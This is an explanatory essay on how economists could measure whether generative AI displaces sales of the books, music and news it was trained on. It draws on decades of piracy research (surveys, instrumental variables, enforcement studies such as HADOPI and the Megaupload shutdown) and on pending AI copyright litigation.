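# Measuring Whether Generative AI Displaces the Works It Was Trained On

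## What market substitution means and how economists measure it

Market substitution happens when people use one product in place of another that they would otherwise have bought, licensed or visited. In the dispute over generative AI, the substitute is a model's output, and the product it replaces is a book, photograph, song or news article made by a person. This is more contentious than ordinary competition because developers copied works of the same kind to build the models. Whether this causes a loss, and how large, is an empirical question. Economists have studied closely related problems for two decades, and many have estimated how much file sharing reduced record sales. Their methods are the obvious ones to try on AI.

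A generative model is software that produces text, images, music or video on request. To train one, a developer runs a very large collection of existing material through the software and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce its errors. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025), a volume by economists whom the US Copyright Office convened, lists pages scraped from the public web, Wikipedia and digitised books among the common collections. Training produces statistical patterns drawn from all the works together. The economists noted that researchers had no practical way to work out how much a single novel or song lyric contributed to a given output, which makes it hard to tell whose sale was lost.

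A model sometimes reproduces a work almost word for word, and that output competes with the original much as a pirated copy does. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who wrote the chapter on demand in Lutes's volume, think AI output can also compete with works it doesn't resemble. Recording artists often buy songs from songwriters. If a model can write good enough songs for much less money, some artists will use those instead, and songwriters will lose income. But they also describe an aspiring artist who could never have licensed a professional's song and who makes a record with an AI one. Because cases like this take no sale from a songwriter, the number of AI outputs is a poor guide to lost sales.

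### The economic case for copyright

Writing a book costs far more than copying it. If anyone could sell copies, competition would push the price towards the cost of making one more, which is close to zero for a digital file, and the author might never recover the cost of writing the book. Copyright gives the author a temporary monopoly over copies, which keeps the price up and so raises the return to creating. *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines* (De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel, 2024) adds that the monopoly often matters at least as much for the people who develop a work as for the person who thought of it. For example, many people write novels with no prospect of payment, but hardly anyone would film a script if competitors could sell the finished film the next day.

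This reduces public access to works. Suppose an e-book costs nothing to deliver but sells for $15. A reader who would have paid only $10 goes without it, and economists call that lost benefit deadweight loss. Later creators may also have to pay for the existing works they build on.

Rob and Waldfogel (2004), in *Piracy on the High C's*, estimated in dollars how much the record industry lost and students gained from free downloading. They surveyed American students about the albums they had bought and downloaded and how much they valued each one. Among students at the University of Pennsylvania, downloading cut spending on hit albums by about $25 per student, from $126, and raised the benefit to students by $70. Of that $70, $25 was money the record industry would otherwise have received. The other $45 was recovered deadweight loss, the value students got from music they would never have paid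 for.

Rob and Waldfogel's figures show that a lost sale and a social loss are different quantities. They don't show that piracy benefited society overall, because the study took the supply of music as given, and copyright exists to protect the supply of future music. De Rassenfosse and colleagues state plainly that the goal is not to preserve revenue for works that already exist. On this view, lost revenue matters to the extent that it discourages new works, which depends on what those works cost to make. In music, piracy reduced revenue significantly, but digital tools also made recording and distribution cheap (bringing an album to market had traditionally cost roughly a million dollars), and the number of new songs rose sharply. AI could likewise divert demand from creators while making their work cheaper to produce.

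### Substitutes, complements and the displacement rate

Two products are substitutes if easier access to one lowers sales of the other, and complements if it raises them. The same two products can be substitutes for some people and complements for others.

File sharing is the standard example. In *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007) set out three possible effects before turning to the data. One listener may download an album instead of buying it. Another may discover a band through file sharing and then buy its records. A third may download music they would never have bought at the shop price, which leaves sales unchanged. Theory can't establish which group is larger, so economists have to measure the net effect.

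Economists usually summarize that net effect with the displacement rate, which is the number of sales the original loses for each unit of the alternative that people consume. A rate of 1 means that each unit consumed replaces one purchase of the original, and a rate of 0 means that sales don't change. A negative rate means that the alternative is a complement, increasing sales of the original on balance.

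Any such figure rests on a counterfactual, which is what sales would have been without the thing whose effect is being measured. Nobody ever observes it. Rob and Waldfogel had to construct theirs. The students in their sample had bought an average of 2.61 albums in the past year and downloaded 1.24. At a displacement rate of 0.2, those downloads replaced about 0.25 purchases, so without downloading the average student would have bought 2.86 albums. Downloading had therefore reduced purchases by about 9 percent. The rate alone would not have given that answer. A high rate does little damage if few people use the alternative, and a low one can ruin a market if everybody does. (With generative AI there is also a choice of counterfactual, between a world without the models and a world in which developers trained them on other works.)

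### The basic regression

Most studies of displacement start from some version of one equation:

Sᵢ = a + b·Aᵢ + c·Xᵢ + eᵢ

The subscript i labels a work, such as an album. S is its sales, and A is how much of the alternative people consumed, such as the number of free copies they downloaded. X stands for the controls, which are other measurable influences on sales, such as genre or the artist's earlier success. e stands for everything the researcher can't measure. A regression finds the values of a, b and c that fit the data most closely.

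The displacement rate is the coefficient b with its sign reversed. If b is −0.2, each additional free copy is associated with 0.2 fewer sales among works with the same values of the controls, and the displacement rate is 0.2. At that rate, 1,000 free copies displace a net 200 sales.

Rob and Waldfogel estimated the equation across people instead of works, comparing 412 students who downloaded and bought different amounts, with controls such as income and interest in music. For albums acquired in the past year, their simplest estimates were between 0.17 and 0.19. They preferred data on people because differences in taste can look like displacement in a comparison of albums. If some people only buy, others only download, and the two groups like different music, albums that sell well might get few downloads even though no downloads replaced purchases.

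For generative models, A is hard even to define. Unlike a pirated album, which is a copy of one particular album, an AI-written romance novel doesn't stand in for any particular novel. Researchers can instead use AI exposure, meaning how strongly a product, genre or market faces competition from AI output, but then b no longer represents lost sales per copy.

A bigger problem with the sentence "1,000 free copies cost 200 sales" is that "cost" implies causation, while the regression estimates only an association. Economists call the reasons, if there are any, for reading that association as a causal effect "identification".

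### Why the raw correlation misleads

Popular works sell more, and people also copy them more. This is enough to wreck a naive comparison.

Suppose every five downloads of an album displace one sale, so the true displacement rate is 0.2. Without file sharing, a hit album would sell 10,000 copies and an obscure one 500. People download the hit 5,000 times and the obscure album 100 times, which reduces their sales to 9,000 and 480. A researcher who sees only downloads and sales finds that the hit has 4,900 more downloads and 8,520 more sales, so each download appears to add about 1.7 sales even though it reduces sales by 0.2.

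Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf matched logs from two file-sharing servers to American sales figures for 680 albums over 17 weeks in late 2002. The best-selling quarter of albums averaged 200 downloads in the logs, compared with 11 for the worst-selling quarter.

A positive correlation between the sales of two products doesn't show that one increases demand for the other. Rob and Waldfogel give the example of two record shops, Sam Goody and HMV. Virtually nobody buys the same album at both, so each sale at one displaces a sale at the other. Yet an album's weekly sales at the two shops surely rise and fall together, because both depend on its popularity.

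Controlling for popularity helps only as far as researchers can measure it, and much of it goes unmeasured. Data on individuals have a similar problem, because keen music fans both buy more and download more, which hides displacement. The bias can also run the other way. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf point out that file sharing appeals to people with plenty of time and little money, who would have bought few CDs anyway. Comparing them with everyone else exaggerates lost sales, so researchers can't assume that a naive estimate is a lower bound.

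### Fixed effects, instrumental variables and difference-in-differences

Economists have three standard remedies, all of which use only variation in A that is unrelated to popularity.

Fixed effects give every work its own baseline, so the regression compares each work only with itself at other times. Researchers can test, for example, whether an album sold less in the weeks when people downloaded it more. This removes a hit's permanent advantage over an obscure album, but it doesn't remove the effect of changes in popularity. An album that appears on television in week six will gain both downloads and sales that week, which is why Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf regarded album fixed effects as an imperfect fix. Researchers can also give each person a baseline. When Rob and Waldfogel did so, comparing each student's purchases and downloads of hits across release years, their estimate went from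 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, to a statistically significant 0.08.

An instrumental variable is something that shifts exposure to the alternative but affects sales in no other way. The best-known example in this literature is German school holidays. German users supplied about one in six of the files Americans downloaded, and German teenagers spent more time online when they were off school, which made files easier to get in the United States. German states stagger their holidays to spread out tourism and traffic, which has no obvious bearing on how much Americans want a particular record. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf could therefore test whether the extra American downloads that the holidays produced reduced American sales. The estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

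The method depends on the instrument affecting sales in no other way than through downloading, which the data can never fully confirm. Rob and Waldfogel used broadband access as their instrument, since students with fast connections download more, and they admitted that it would fail if music fans sought out fast connections. Even when an instrument removes a bias, the estimate can still be too noisy to be much use. Theirs gave displacement rates of 0.88 and 1.47 for recent albums, far above their simple estimates and much less precise. A rate of 1.47 would mean that each downloaded album reduced sales by almost one and a half albums, which is hard to believe literally.

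Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change over the same period in an unaffected one. If sales fall by 12 percent in a market where people can use the alternative and by 5 percent in a similar market where they can't, the estimated effect is a fall of 7 percentage points. This works only if sales in the two markets would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf made a rough comparison of this kind across American time zones. People in the east could download from Europeans more conveniently, so if file sharing was reducing record sales, sales should have dropped faster there, and they did not. I put limited weight on that result because people in the west could share files too, so the comparison can only measure the effect of somewhat easier downloading.

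### Why courts and legislatures want the number

*The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) reported dozens of pending lawsuits over AI and copyright in the United States. Many depend on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, based partly on how the copying affects the market for the original. In the largest group of cases against OpenAI, publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were awaiting a ruling in early November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The law professor Matthew Sag told the court that the harms the plaintiffs claim are "largely unsupported" (Sag, 2026, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*).

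The plaintiffs also have other kinds of evidence. Unsealed documents show OpenAI and Microsoft employees privately warning that their products could replace journalism, according to Katz (2026), in *OpenAI’s Head of ChatGPT Warned Publishers Faced an ‘Existential Threat’*. These warnings show what insiders expected, but they don't measure lost subscriptions.

Legislators also need estimates of what creators are losing to AI. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to leave the fair use question to the courts and to consider a voluntary licensing system. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) lists compulsory licences and opt-outs for creators among the other options for 2027. Each option would move money or control between creators and developers, and it is hard to say how much should move without some idea of those losses.

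The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, compares four possible rules on training data in an economic assessment required by Parliament. It gives no monetary estimates of costs or benefits and no preferred option, because the evidence was incomplete and changing quickly. In October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to the creative industries minister, Ian Murray. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she complained that the government had still not said what regulatory action it intended to take, and asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright.

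## Decide which loss is to be measured

"Does AI substitute for its training works?" sounds like one question, but it has several answers, because the size of a loss depends on the counterfactual. People arguing about AI and copyright have at least four in mind:

- Generative models don't exist. The gap between sales in that world and actual sales is the total effect.
- Developers build the same models without the disputed works. The gap is the training effect.
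- Developers leave out one particular work and keep everything else. The gap is that work's own contribution.
- Developers train on everything but stop the models from reproducing passages. The gap is the loss from reproduction alone.

A songwriter whose commissions have stopped wants to know the total effect of generative AI. A publisher who argues that developers should not have trained on its books needs to know the training effect, which may be much smaller.

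### A worked example

Suppose a novel would sell 10,000 copies if there were no generative models. It would sell 9,000 if a developer trained a model without the disputed works, which are this novel and several thousand other copyrighted books, because some readers would still choose that model's stories instead. It would sell 8,705 if the developer left out only this novel, and 8,700 with the actual model, which was trained on everything.

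The total loss is 1,300 copies, and it splits into two parts:

total effect = training effect + competition from a model trained on other material

(10,000 − 8,700) = (9,000 − 8,700) + (10,000 − 9,000)

1,300 = 300 + 1,000

This holds for any numbers, since the 9,000 cancels out. The novel's own contribution is 8,705 − 8,700, or 5 copies, which are part of the 300. If a filter that blocked the novel's passages would raise sales to 8,703, reproduction accounts for 3 of those 5 copies.

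An author can therefore be right that AI has cost her 13 percent of her sales even if a developer is also right that training on her book cost her almost nothing.

Either part of the loss can also be negative. A chatbot that has learned about a novel may recommend it, so training on a book could raise its sales even while AI stories reduce them.

The 9,000 is the hardest figure to estimate, because "the same models trained without the disputed works" can mean very different things. If the disputed works are one author's ten novels, the model barely changes without them. If they are all the fiction still in copyright, the developer has to teach the model storytelling from much older books. The figure also depends on what the developer would have used instead. Experts in patent disputes handle a similar problem by looking for a "non-infringing alternative". IPWatchdog's *‘Artificially Intelligent’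 Economics of Fair Use* likens this to valuing the creative part of a historical biography by comparing its sales with those of a purely factual account. For a model, the alternative might be public-domain books, licensed books or less text, and each would give a different training effect.

The counterfactual also has to assume that every developer left the novels out. If only one company did, readers could switch to a rival's model, and sales would hardly recover. Evidence about a single company's model has the same limitation. When thirteen authors sued Meta over its Llama language models, Meta produced data showing that the launch of its model had not changed their sales, according to Mass Law Blog. But ChatGPT was already on the market when Llama came out. At best, the data measure the effect of adding one more model, not the total effect or the training effect.

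The total effect and the training effect are easy to confuse, as a legal-research case shows. ROSS Intelligence built an AI search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. ROSS trained it on about 25,000 memos, whose writers had drawn on thousands of Westlaw headnotes (short editorial summaries of points of law). The appeals judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that some law firms switched from Westlaw to ROSS. Those switches are evidence of the total effect of ROSS's product. To find the training effect, we would need to know how many firms would have switched to a version trained on questions that ROSS's contractors wrote from scratch. That version might have been nearly as good, or ROSS might never have finished it.

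### Why one book can matter so little

Part of the explanation is that the loss is divided among many books. If 6,000 disputed books contributed equally and independently to the loss of 300 copies, each would account for a twentieth of a copy. The novel's presence in the training data probably affects its own sales more than that, so the example attributes 5 lost copies to it.

The other reason is redundancy. Suppose a model learns the same plotting tricks from two detective novels. If the developer removes only one novel, the model still learns the tricks from the other, so each novel's own contribution is zero. If the developer removes both, the model doesn't learn the tricks at all, so their joint contribution is not zero.

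*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) defines mathematically which outputs depend on a given work. It treats each work as a point in space and a generator as a rule that turns a collection of works into everything the software could produce from it. If C is the collection, c is one work in it and g(C) is the set of possible outputs, then the outputs that depend on c are those in g(C) but not in g(C without c).

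One of their generators can produce anything that lies between existing works. If four works lie on a line at 0, 1, 9 and 10, it can reach every point from 0 to 10. Without the work at 9, it can still reach all of them. Without the work at 10, it loses the stretch from 9 to 10, which has length 1. Without both, it can reach only the points from 0 to 1, so it loses a length of 9, although the losses measured one work at a time add up to only 1.

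Liang and Lu prove more generally that more outputs can depend on a group of works than on its members separately. They infer that creators who sue or license as a group may have a stronger claim than the sum of their individual ones. It also follows that a developer who shows that no single book mattered has not shown that the books didn't matter together.

Liang and Lu also ask how the share of outputs that depends on any single work changes as the collection grows. It shrinks towards zero if new works mostly stay close to earlier ones, so that extreme novelty is very rare. But if breakthroughs keep arriving, some outputs can go on depending on individual works however large the collection gets. They suggest that genre fiction may fit the first case and literary fiction the second.

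These results describe what a generator could produce, not what people buy. They also assume that a generator can reproduce every work in its collection and that adding a work never removes a possible output, which isn't fully true of real models. But the point about redundancy doesn't depend on these assumptions, and it's the main reason to estimate the training effect for a group of works.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of works, such as one author's books, is an important exception. The 2026 paper *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* puts the time needed to fine-tune a model on 20 novels at three to four hours. When the same person wrote all of those novels, few other books can replace them, so leaving them out could change the output a great deal.

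### How the sales are lost

The same 1,300 copies could disappear in different ways, and a study designed to detect one of them may miss the rest.

The most direct loss comes from reproduced text, such as a chapter that a model prints on request. In 2025 two federal courts considered whether training on books was fair use, in cases against Meta and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Both noted that the models could not generate free copies of the books, according to Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*, so this loss was probably close to zero for those plaintiffs. It is hard to check for everyone else. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes a test of Llama models that used more than a year of GPU time to cover about 0.1 percent of the titles in Books3, a collection of books on which Meta trained them. A positive result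 shows that someone could extract a passage, but a sale is lost only if a reader does so and would otherwise have paid.

A model can also imitate a style without copying any text. Liang and Lu print a passage that ChatGPT-5.2 wrote in the manner of Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*. It uses short, bare sentences to describe a woman and a boy crossing a bridge, and none of it appears in the novel. Such imitation threatens authors whose readers value their voice. For these authors, the relevant counterfactual is often a model trained without any of their books.

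AI-written books can crowd out human-written ones without resembling any particular author's work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) recounts how the US Copyright Office described thousands of AI-written romance novels reducing sales of human-written ones. This effect is called market dilution, and the Office considered it "uncharted territory". Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Meta case, thought it would affect well-known authors less than others. If he is right, the average loss across all books could be small even if new authors lose most of their readers. The 1,000 copies in the example are also likely to matter most for crowding, because a model trained on other romance novels could flood the same market.

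For news and reference sites, the loss is usually a visit. Michael Smith and Rahul Telang, writing in Lutes's volume, describe a reader who asks a chatbot to summarise a newspaper's stories for the day and expand on a few. That reader has less reason to keep a subscription. The newspaper may also lose fees from news aggregators if the chatbot draws readers away from those aggregators. Training may have little to do with either loss, because a chatbot that looks up today's article on the web can replace a visit even if its developer never trained it on the newspaper.

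Several of these mechanisms can operate within the training effect at once. The law professor Christopher Yoo proposes that courts ask which feature of the copying caused the loss, according to an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Yoo on Market Dilution, Fair Use, and AI* (2026). Under his test, courts would count sales lost to reproduced expression, but not sales lost only because the new works share a genre or use the same facts. That would split the 300 copies again. It would also require comparison with a model that nobody knows how to build, one that has learned the conventions of romance from these novels but nothing about how their authors wrote.

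### The problem with counting licence fees

Creators also say they lost the fee a developer should have paid for permission to train. Unlike the other losses, this one doesn't involve readers. If the developer had paid for a licence and then trained the same model, the novel would still sell 8,700 copies, and the author would also have the fee.

Counting an unpaid licence fee as evidence of market harm makes the argument circular. In a fair use case, the court considers market harm to help it decide whether the developer needed permission. The developer owed a fee only if it needed permission, so counting the unpaid fee as harm assumes the answer to the question before the court. The same reasoning would defeat the fair use defence of a book reviewer who quotes a paragraph, since the author could have charged for the quotation.

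Fenwick reports that both courts in the book cases rejected the fee argument and that the Meta court called it "circular". In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), the trial court reached the opposite conclusion and found harm to a market for legal AI training data.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that a market for training data now exists. *Position* (2026) argues that developers who take works for free are bypassing it. Lutes's volume lists some of the deals: Stable Audio licensed more than 800,000 audio files from the music library AudioSparx, and OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and others.

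Deals like these are better evidence of how much a fee would be than of whether developers owe one. A company unsure how a court will rule may pay to avoid a lawsuit, so the price partly reflects uncertainty about the same legal question the deal is used as evidence for. Some deals also cover uses other than training, such as Microsoft's licensing of news for its Copilot Daily feature.

The loss is even harder to identify when the owner refuses to sell a licence. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports Thomson Reuters' argument on appeal that ROSS had shown there was a market by paying a third party after failing to get a licence. ROSS replied that nobody else had used headnotes for AI. Whoever is right about the market, Thomson Reuters would have received no fee if ROSS had respected its refusal, so it could have lost customers but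 not licence income.

### Works, authors and markets

The loss to one work can differ from the loss to its author. IPWatchdog describes a writer who puts work online for free so that readers will buy other titles. If a chatbot replaces visits to the free work, the writer loses sales of the paid books, but the free work loses no revenue because it never earned any. AI could also lead readers from an author's old novel to the new one, in which case the old novel loses sales but the author may not lose income overall.

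A work can also lose sales without the market as a whole shrinking. Suppose chatbots recommend famous novelists so often that readers drop lesser-known ones. Sales would shift from the lesser-known books to the famous ones, but total spending on human-written fiction might not change. A study comparing the two groups would find a large gap, but it would be wrong to scale that gap up to the whole industry.

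The loss to future works is even harder to see. The invented novel is already written, but the 1,300 missing sales may keep its author from writing another. Given copyright's purpose, this loss may matter most for policy, but sales data can't include books that were never written. Smith and Telang cite research on piracy in which lower revenue reduced the quantity and quality of new work.

Counting new titles could also miss a loss. Reimers and Waldfogel point out that new genres come from many people trying variations, a few of which unexpectedly succeed. If cheap formulaic work crowds out those experiments, the number of new songs could rise while fewer of them lead to new genres. Future readers can also lose access to works that AI output hasn't replaced. Smith and Telang expect some publishers to put free pages behind paywalls so that developers have to negotiate, which would shut out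 ordinary readers too.

A researcher therefore has to choose the loss before choosing the data.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| How much have generative models reduced sales? | Changes in sales of works with high and low AI exposure, before and after the models spread |
| How much of that loss comes from training on the disputed works? | What people buy when they can use models trained with those works, compared with similar models trained without them |
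| How much did one book contribute to its own loss? | Retraining without the book, or an approximation to it, followed by a test of whether readers' choices change |
| How much comes from reproduced passages? | Records of how often users obtain passages, and sales before and after a developer blocks them |
| Do readers accept an imitation in place of the author? | Experiments in which readers choose between the two at realistic prices, checked against actual sales |
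| Do AI answers replace visits? | Traffic, subscriptions and advertising revenue with and without the answers |
| How large is a lost licence fee, if developers owe one? | Prices in deals for similar works and the same use |
| Has an author lost income? | Earnings from all of the author's works, including those that free work helps to sell |
| Has the market for human-made works shrunk? | Total spending on those works, compared with an estimate of what it would have been without AI |
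| Will there be fewer or worse new works? | Several years of data on who starts and stops creating, what they produce and how much audiences value it |

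## Methods from piracy research: measuring sales lost to free copies

Piracy researchers have a simpler counterfactual than anyone studying AI, namely a market with the same albums, films and books but no free copies. They have still argued for two decades about how much free copies reduce sales. They mostly disagree about whether each study found changes in piracy that weren't caused by the popularity of the works themselves.

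### Asking students what they bought and downloaded

Rob and Waldfogel surveyed students at four American universities in the winter of 2003–04 and estimated a loss of about one sale for every five downloads. They asked about 261 recent hits and the albums students had acquired in the past year. In their simple estimates, they assume that without downloading, a student who downloads a lot would have bought as many albums as a similar student who downloads little.

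Students at the University of Pennsylvania, nearly all of whom had fast connections, had downloaded an average of 7.2 of the hits, compared with 1.7 to 3.2 at the other three universities. They had also bought an average of 7.2, compared with 8.2 to 11.1 at the others. Using the university as an instrument for downloading, Rob and Waldfogel estimated a displacement rate of 0.25 for hits. But Penn students were also richer than the others, and although the regression controls for income, the universities surely differed in ways the questionnaire did not measure.

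The estimate also depended on which years were included. The simple comparison showed almost no displacement across all the hits since 1999, but a rate of about 0.09 for hits from 2003 alone. Only about a fifth of the students had fast connections in 1999, so many of them had bought the older albums before downloading was practical. Including years when few people could use an alternative makes its effect look smaller than it later became.

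Rob and Waldfogel also estimated the loss without comparing people, by asking 92 Penn students how much they would have been willing to pay for each album when they got it. Of the 592 albums these students had downloaded, 154 had been worth at least $15 to them, about the shop price. If the students would have bought exactly those albums, the displacement rate was 154/592, or 0.26. This is close to the regression estimate, but it depends on students remembering what they would have paid for something they got free.

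Rob and Waldfogel warned that their sample wasn't representative and that nobody should scale the result up to the whole industry. People may also lie about illegal downloading. Even honest answers were hard to interpret, because people downloaded individual songs rather than whole albums. A follow-up survey of 25 students suggested that they counted an album as downloaded once they had three or four of its songs.

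### German school holidays

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf used server logs instead of a survey, and compared each album's downloads and sales week by week. The logs covered only about 0.01 percent of the world's downloads, so each logged download stands for thousands. Their results show how large the bias from popularity can be. In the simplest regression, each logged download was associated with about 1,090 extra sales. Giving every album its own baseline reduced the figure to 277. It fell to 3, with a standard error of 194, when the number of German pupils on holiday was used as the instrument.

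The first stage of an estimate like this measures how far the instrument shifts downloading. Each additional million German pupils on holiday was associated with 0.67 more logged downloads per album per week, compared with an average of 4.4. The second stage tests whether sales fell when the holidays raised downloads. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf also checked whether the holidays made files easier to get, and found that Americans waited less time for a download to start when more pupils were off school.

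An estimate that is statistically indistinguishable from zero can still be consistent with a large loss, so the range matters more than the point estimate. Taking all their instrumented estimates together, Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf ruled out a loss of more than 24.1 million albums in 2002. That limit was 3 percent of the 803 million albums sold and less than a third of that year's fall in sales. Their five most precise estimates lowered it to 6 million.

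Rob and Waldfogel objected that music files last. Someone who downloads an album this week may be replacing a purchase they would have made next month, and a week-by-week comparison can miss that lost sale. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf tested for delayed effects by adding up several weeks of downloads, and still found no loss in sales.

### Liebowitz's critique

Stan Liebowitz, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, made the most damaging criticism, which concerns the first stage. In *The Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf File-Sharing Instrument Fails the Laugh Test*, he pointed out that the estimates imply American file sharing would stop if every German pupil went to school. The figures in the article he criticized support this. An average of 9.9 million pupils were on holiday, and at 0.67 downloads per million, they would account for 6.6 weekly downloads per album, more than the actual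 average of 4.4.

In *Why the Oberholzer-Gee/Strumpf Article on File Sharing Is Not Credible* (2016), he estimated that German holidays added less than 0.2 percent to the files available to Americans, far too little to have a measurable effect on their downloading.

Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2016), in *The effect of file sharing on record sales, revisited*, replied that the average is a poor benchmark because downloads were so uneven. In a typical week the median album had none. Going from no pupils on holiday to all of them added 8.3 downloads, which is less than the average for albums with at least one download that week. They also said that Liebowitz had left out vocational students and young children, and had wrongly assumed that Germans had little interest in songs in English. They pointed as well to versions of the regression that don't use the overall number of pupils on holiday,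 but rely on whether the holidays affected some albums more than others, for example because the band was touring Germany.

That last defence works only if the holiday data are right, and Liebowitz (2017) questioned them in *Responding to Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf’s Attempted Defense of Their Piracy Paper*. The article's averages imply that 79 percent of German pupils were on holiday in a typical autumn week, about four times the share implied by the school calendar. The reply had not addressed this discrepancy, although Liebowitz had raised it the year before.

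He also found that the holidays in the article's chart start a week late relative to the download data. If the regressions contain the same error, they compare American downloads with the previous week's German holidays. I am less sure about this criticism, because the text of the 2007 article puts the autumn holiday in one German state in weeks four and five, which matches the calendar. The mistake could therefore be in the chart alone. Outsiders can't check because the main dataset isn't public.

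The two sides disagreed about whether the downloads in the logs rose and fell with file sharing elsewhere. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf reported a correlation of 0.49 with file-sharing traffic on Internet2, a network that mainly connects universities. Liebowitz got −0.68 and printed the numbers he used. Part of the gap may arise because they adjusted for the number of albums on sale each week and he did not. But his numbers also show American downloads in the logs ranging from 1,347 in one week to 29,755 in another, a strangely wide range for something millions of people did every day.

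The near-zero estimate deserves little weight, because the key variable seems to be wrong by a factor of four and nobody has explained why. This does not show that file sharing reduced record sales.

### Why researchers turned to enforcement

By the early 2010s, the weaknesses of surveys were clear, and good instruments were hard to find. Enforcement offered another source of variation, because a new law, a shutdown or a takedown campaign can suddenly make free copies riskier or harder to get. Researchers know the date of the change and can use sellers' sales records to compare the affected country or title with others, so they don't need to count downloads.

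Danaher and Smith (2014) explain in *Gone in 60 Seconds* that once many studies had found harm from piracy, the debate moved on to whether governments could do anything about it.

#### A law in one country

In 2009 France passed a law known as HADOPI, after the agency that enforced it. People caught sharing files would get two warnings, and a third offence within a year could lead to a court case and the suspension of their internet account. In *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014) used data from the four largest record companies to compare weekly iTunes sales in France with those in the UK, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. The design assumes that without the law, French sales would have followed the average of the other five countries.

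French sales tracked that average closely until March 2009, then moved above it and stayed there. Over the following two years the four companies sold about 491,000 tracks a week in France, 22.5 percent more than the estimated 401,000 they would have sold without the law. The increase for albums was similar.

Danaher and colleagues chose the end of March 2009 as their starting date, although the law didn't take effect until October 2009 and the agency sent its first warnings in September 2010. They chose it because French Google searches for "HADOPI" jumped that March, when the bill reached the National Assembly, and they think many people were confused about whether the law already applied. TorrentFreak (2012), a news site about file sharing, objected that French sales had risen more sharply before the law than after it. But the design depends on the gap between France and the other countries,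 and the researchers found no statistically significant gap before the end of March.

I find it more worrying that only one country passed the law. Anything else that raised French iTunes sales that spring would look like an effect of HADOPI. The researchers found that ownership of iPhones and similar devices had grown about as fast in France as in the other countries, so that was an unlikely explanation. They also compared genres. Sales rose by 30 percent for rap and hip hop, which French people pirated most, by 17 percent for rock and pop, and by 7 percent for a group of little-pirated genres including classical and jazz. I would expect this order if the law worked by reducing piracy, but the estimates were too noisy to rule out equal increases.

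Downloads made up only about 20 percent of French music sales in 2011, and the study had no data on CDs. If the publicity persuaded some people to switch from CDs to iTunes, part of the increase wasn't new revenue. The IFPI, the record industry's international trade body, also paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version. In a blog post, Danaher, Smith and Telang complained that people were reading more into the study than the three had intended.

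#### A shutdown that hit some countries harder

On 19 January 2012 the US government shut down Megaupload, a file-hosting site that at one point accounted for 4 percent of the world's internet traffic. The shutdown affected every country at once, so Danaher and Smith had no unaffected country for comparison and instead used differences in the site's popularity between countries. In December 2011 about 17 percent of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its streaming site, compared with less than 2 percent in the United States. If the shutdown turned pirates into customers, sales should have risen more in Spain than in the United States.

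Three film studios provided weekly digital sales and rentals for 12 countries. In simplified form, the model is:

ln(sales) = country baseline + week effect + β × (Megaupload share × after shutdown)

The Megaupload share is the proportion of a country's internet users who visited the sites, and the last term is zero before the shutdown. The lowest of the researchers' preferred estimates of β for purchases was about 2.5. For Spain, 2.5 × 0.169 is 0.42, so sales were about 52 percent higher than they would have been without the shutdown. For the United States, 2.5 × 0.018 is 0.045, an increase of less than 5 percent. Across all 12 countries, Danaher and Smith estimated that the shutdown raised the studios' digital revenue by 6.5 to 8.5 percent over 18 weeks.

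Countries that used Megaupload heavily had smaller Christmas peaks in film sales, so their sales would have looked better in January by comparison even without a shutdown. The researchers still found a relative rise in these countries' sales after removing the Christmas season and allowing each country its own trend. They found no such rise when they repeated the analysis for the following winter, which had no shutdown.

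The evidence that purchases rose is stronger than the estimate of how much they rose in total. Most of the evidence comes from France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico, where Megaupload was popular, but most of the sales were in the United States. Applying the estimate of 2.5 to sales before the shutdown puts about two-fifths of the extra purchases in the United States. That figure is right only if Americans who lost access to Megaupload responded much as Spaniards did.

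The effect may also have differed between films. Danaher and Smith mention research by Peukert and colleagues suggesting that the shutdown increased cinema revenue for blockbusters but reduced it for smaller films. One possible reason is that free copies had served as advertising for the smaller films.

#### Takedowns title by title

Books allow a finer comparison, because a publisher can protect one title and not another. Reimers (2016), in *Can Private Copyright Protection Be Effective?*, studied titles that a company protected by monitoring the internet for illegal copies. The company began protecting titles at different times, so she could compare sales changes for protected titles with those for titles not yet protected. Protection raised e-book sales by more than 14 percent. Most of the gain came from stopping casual infringement, not professional piracy.

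The comparison could mislead if publishers choose which books to protect and when. A publisher who expects a film adaptation to revive sales of an old novel has good reason to protect the book just before its sales would have risen anyway.

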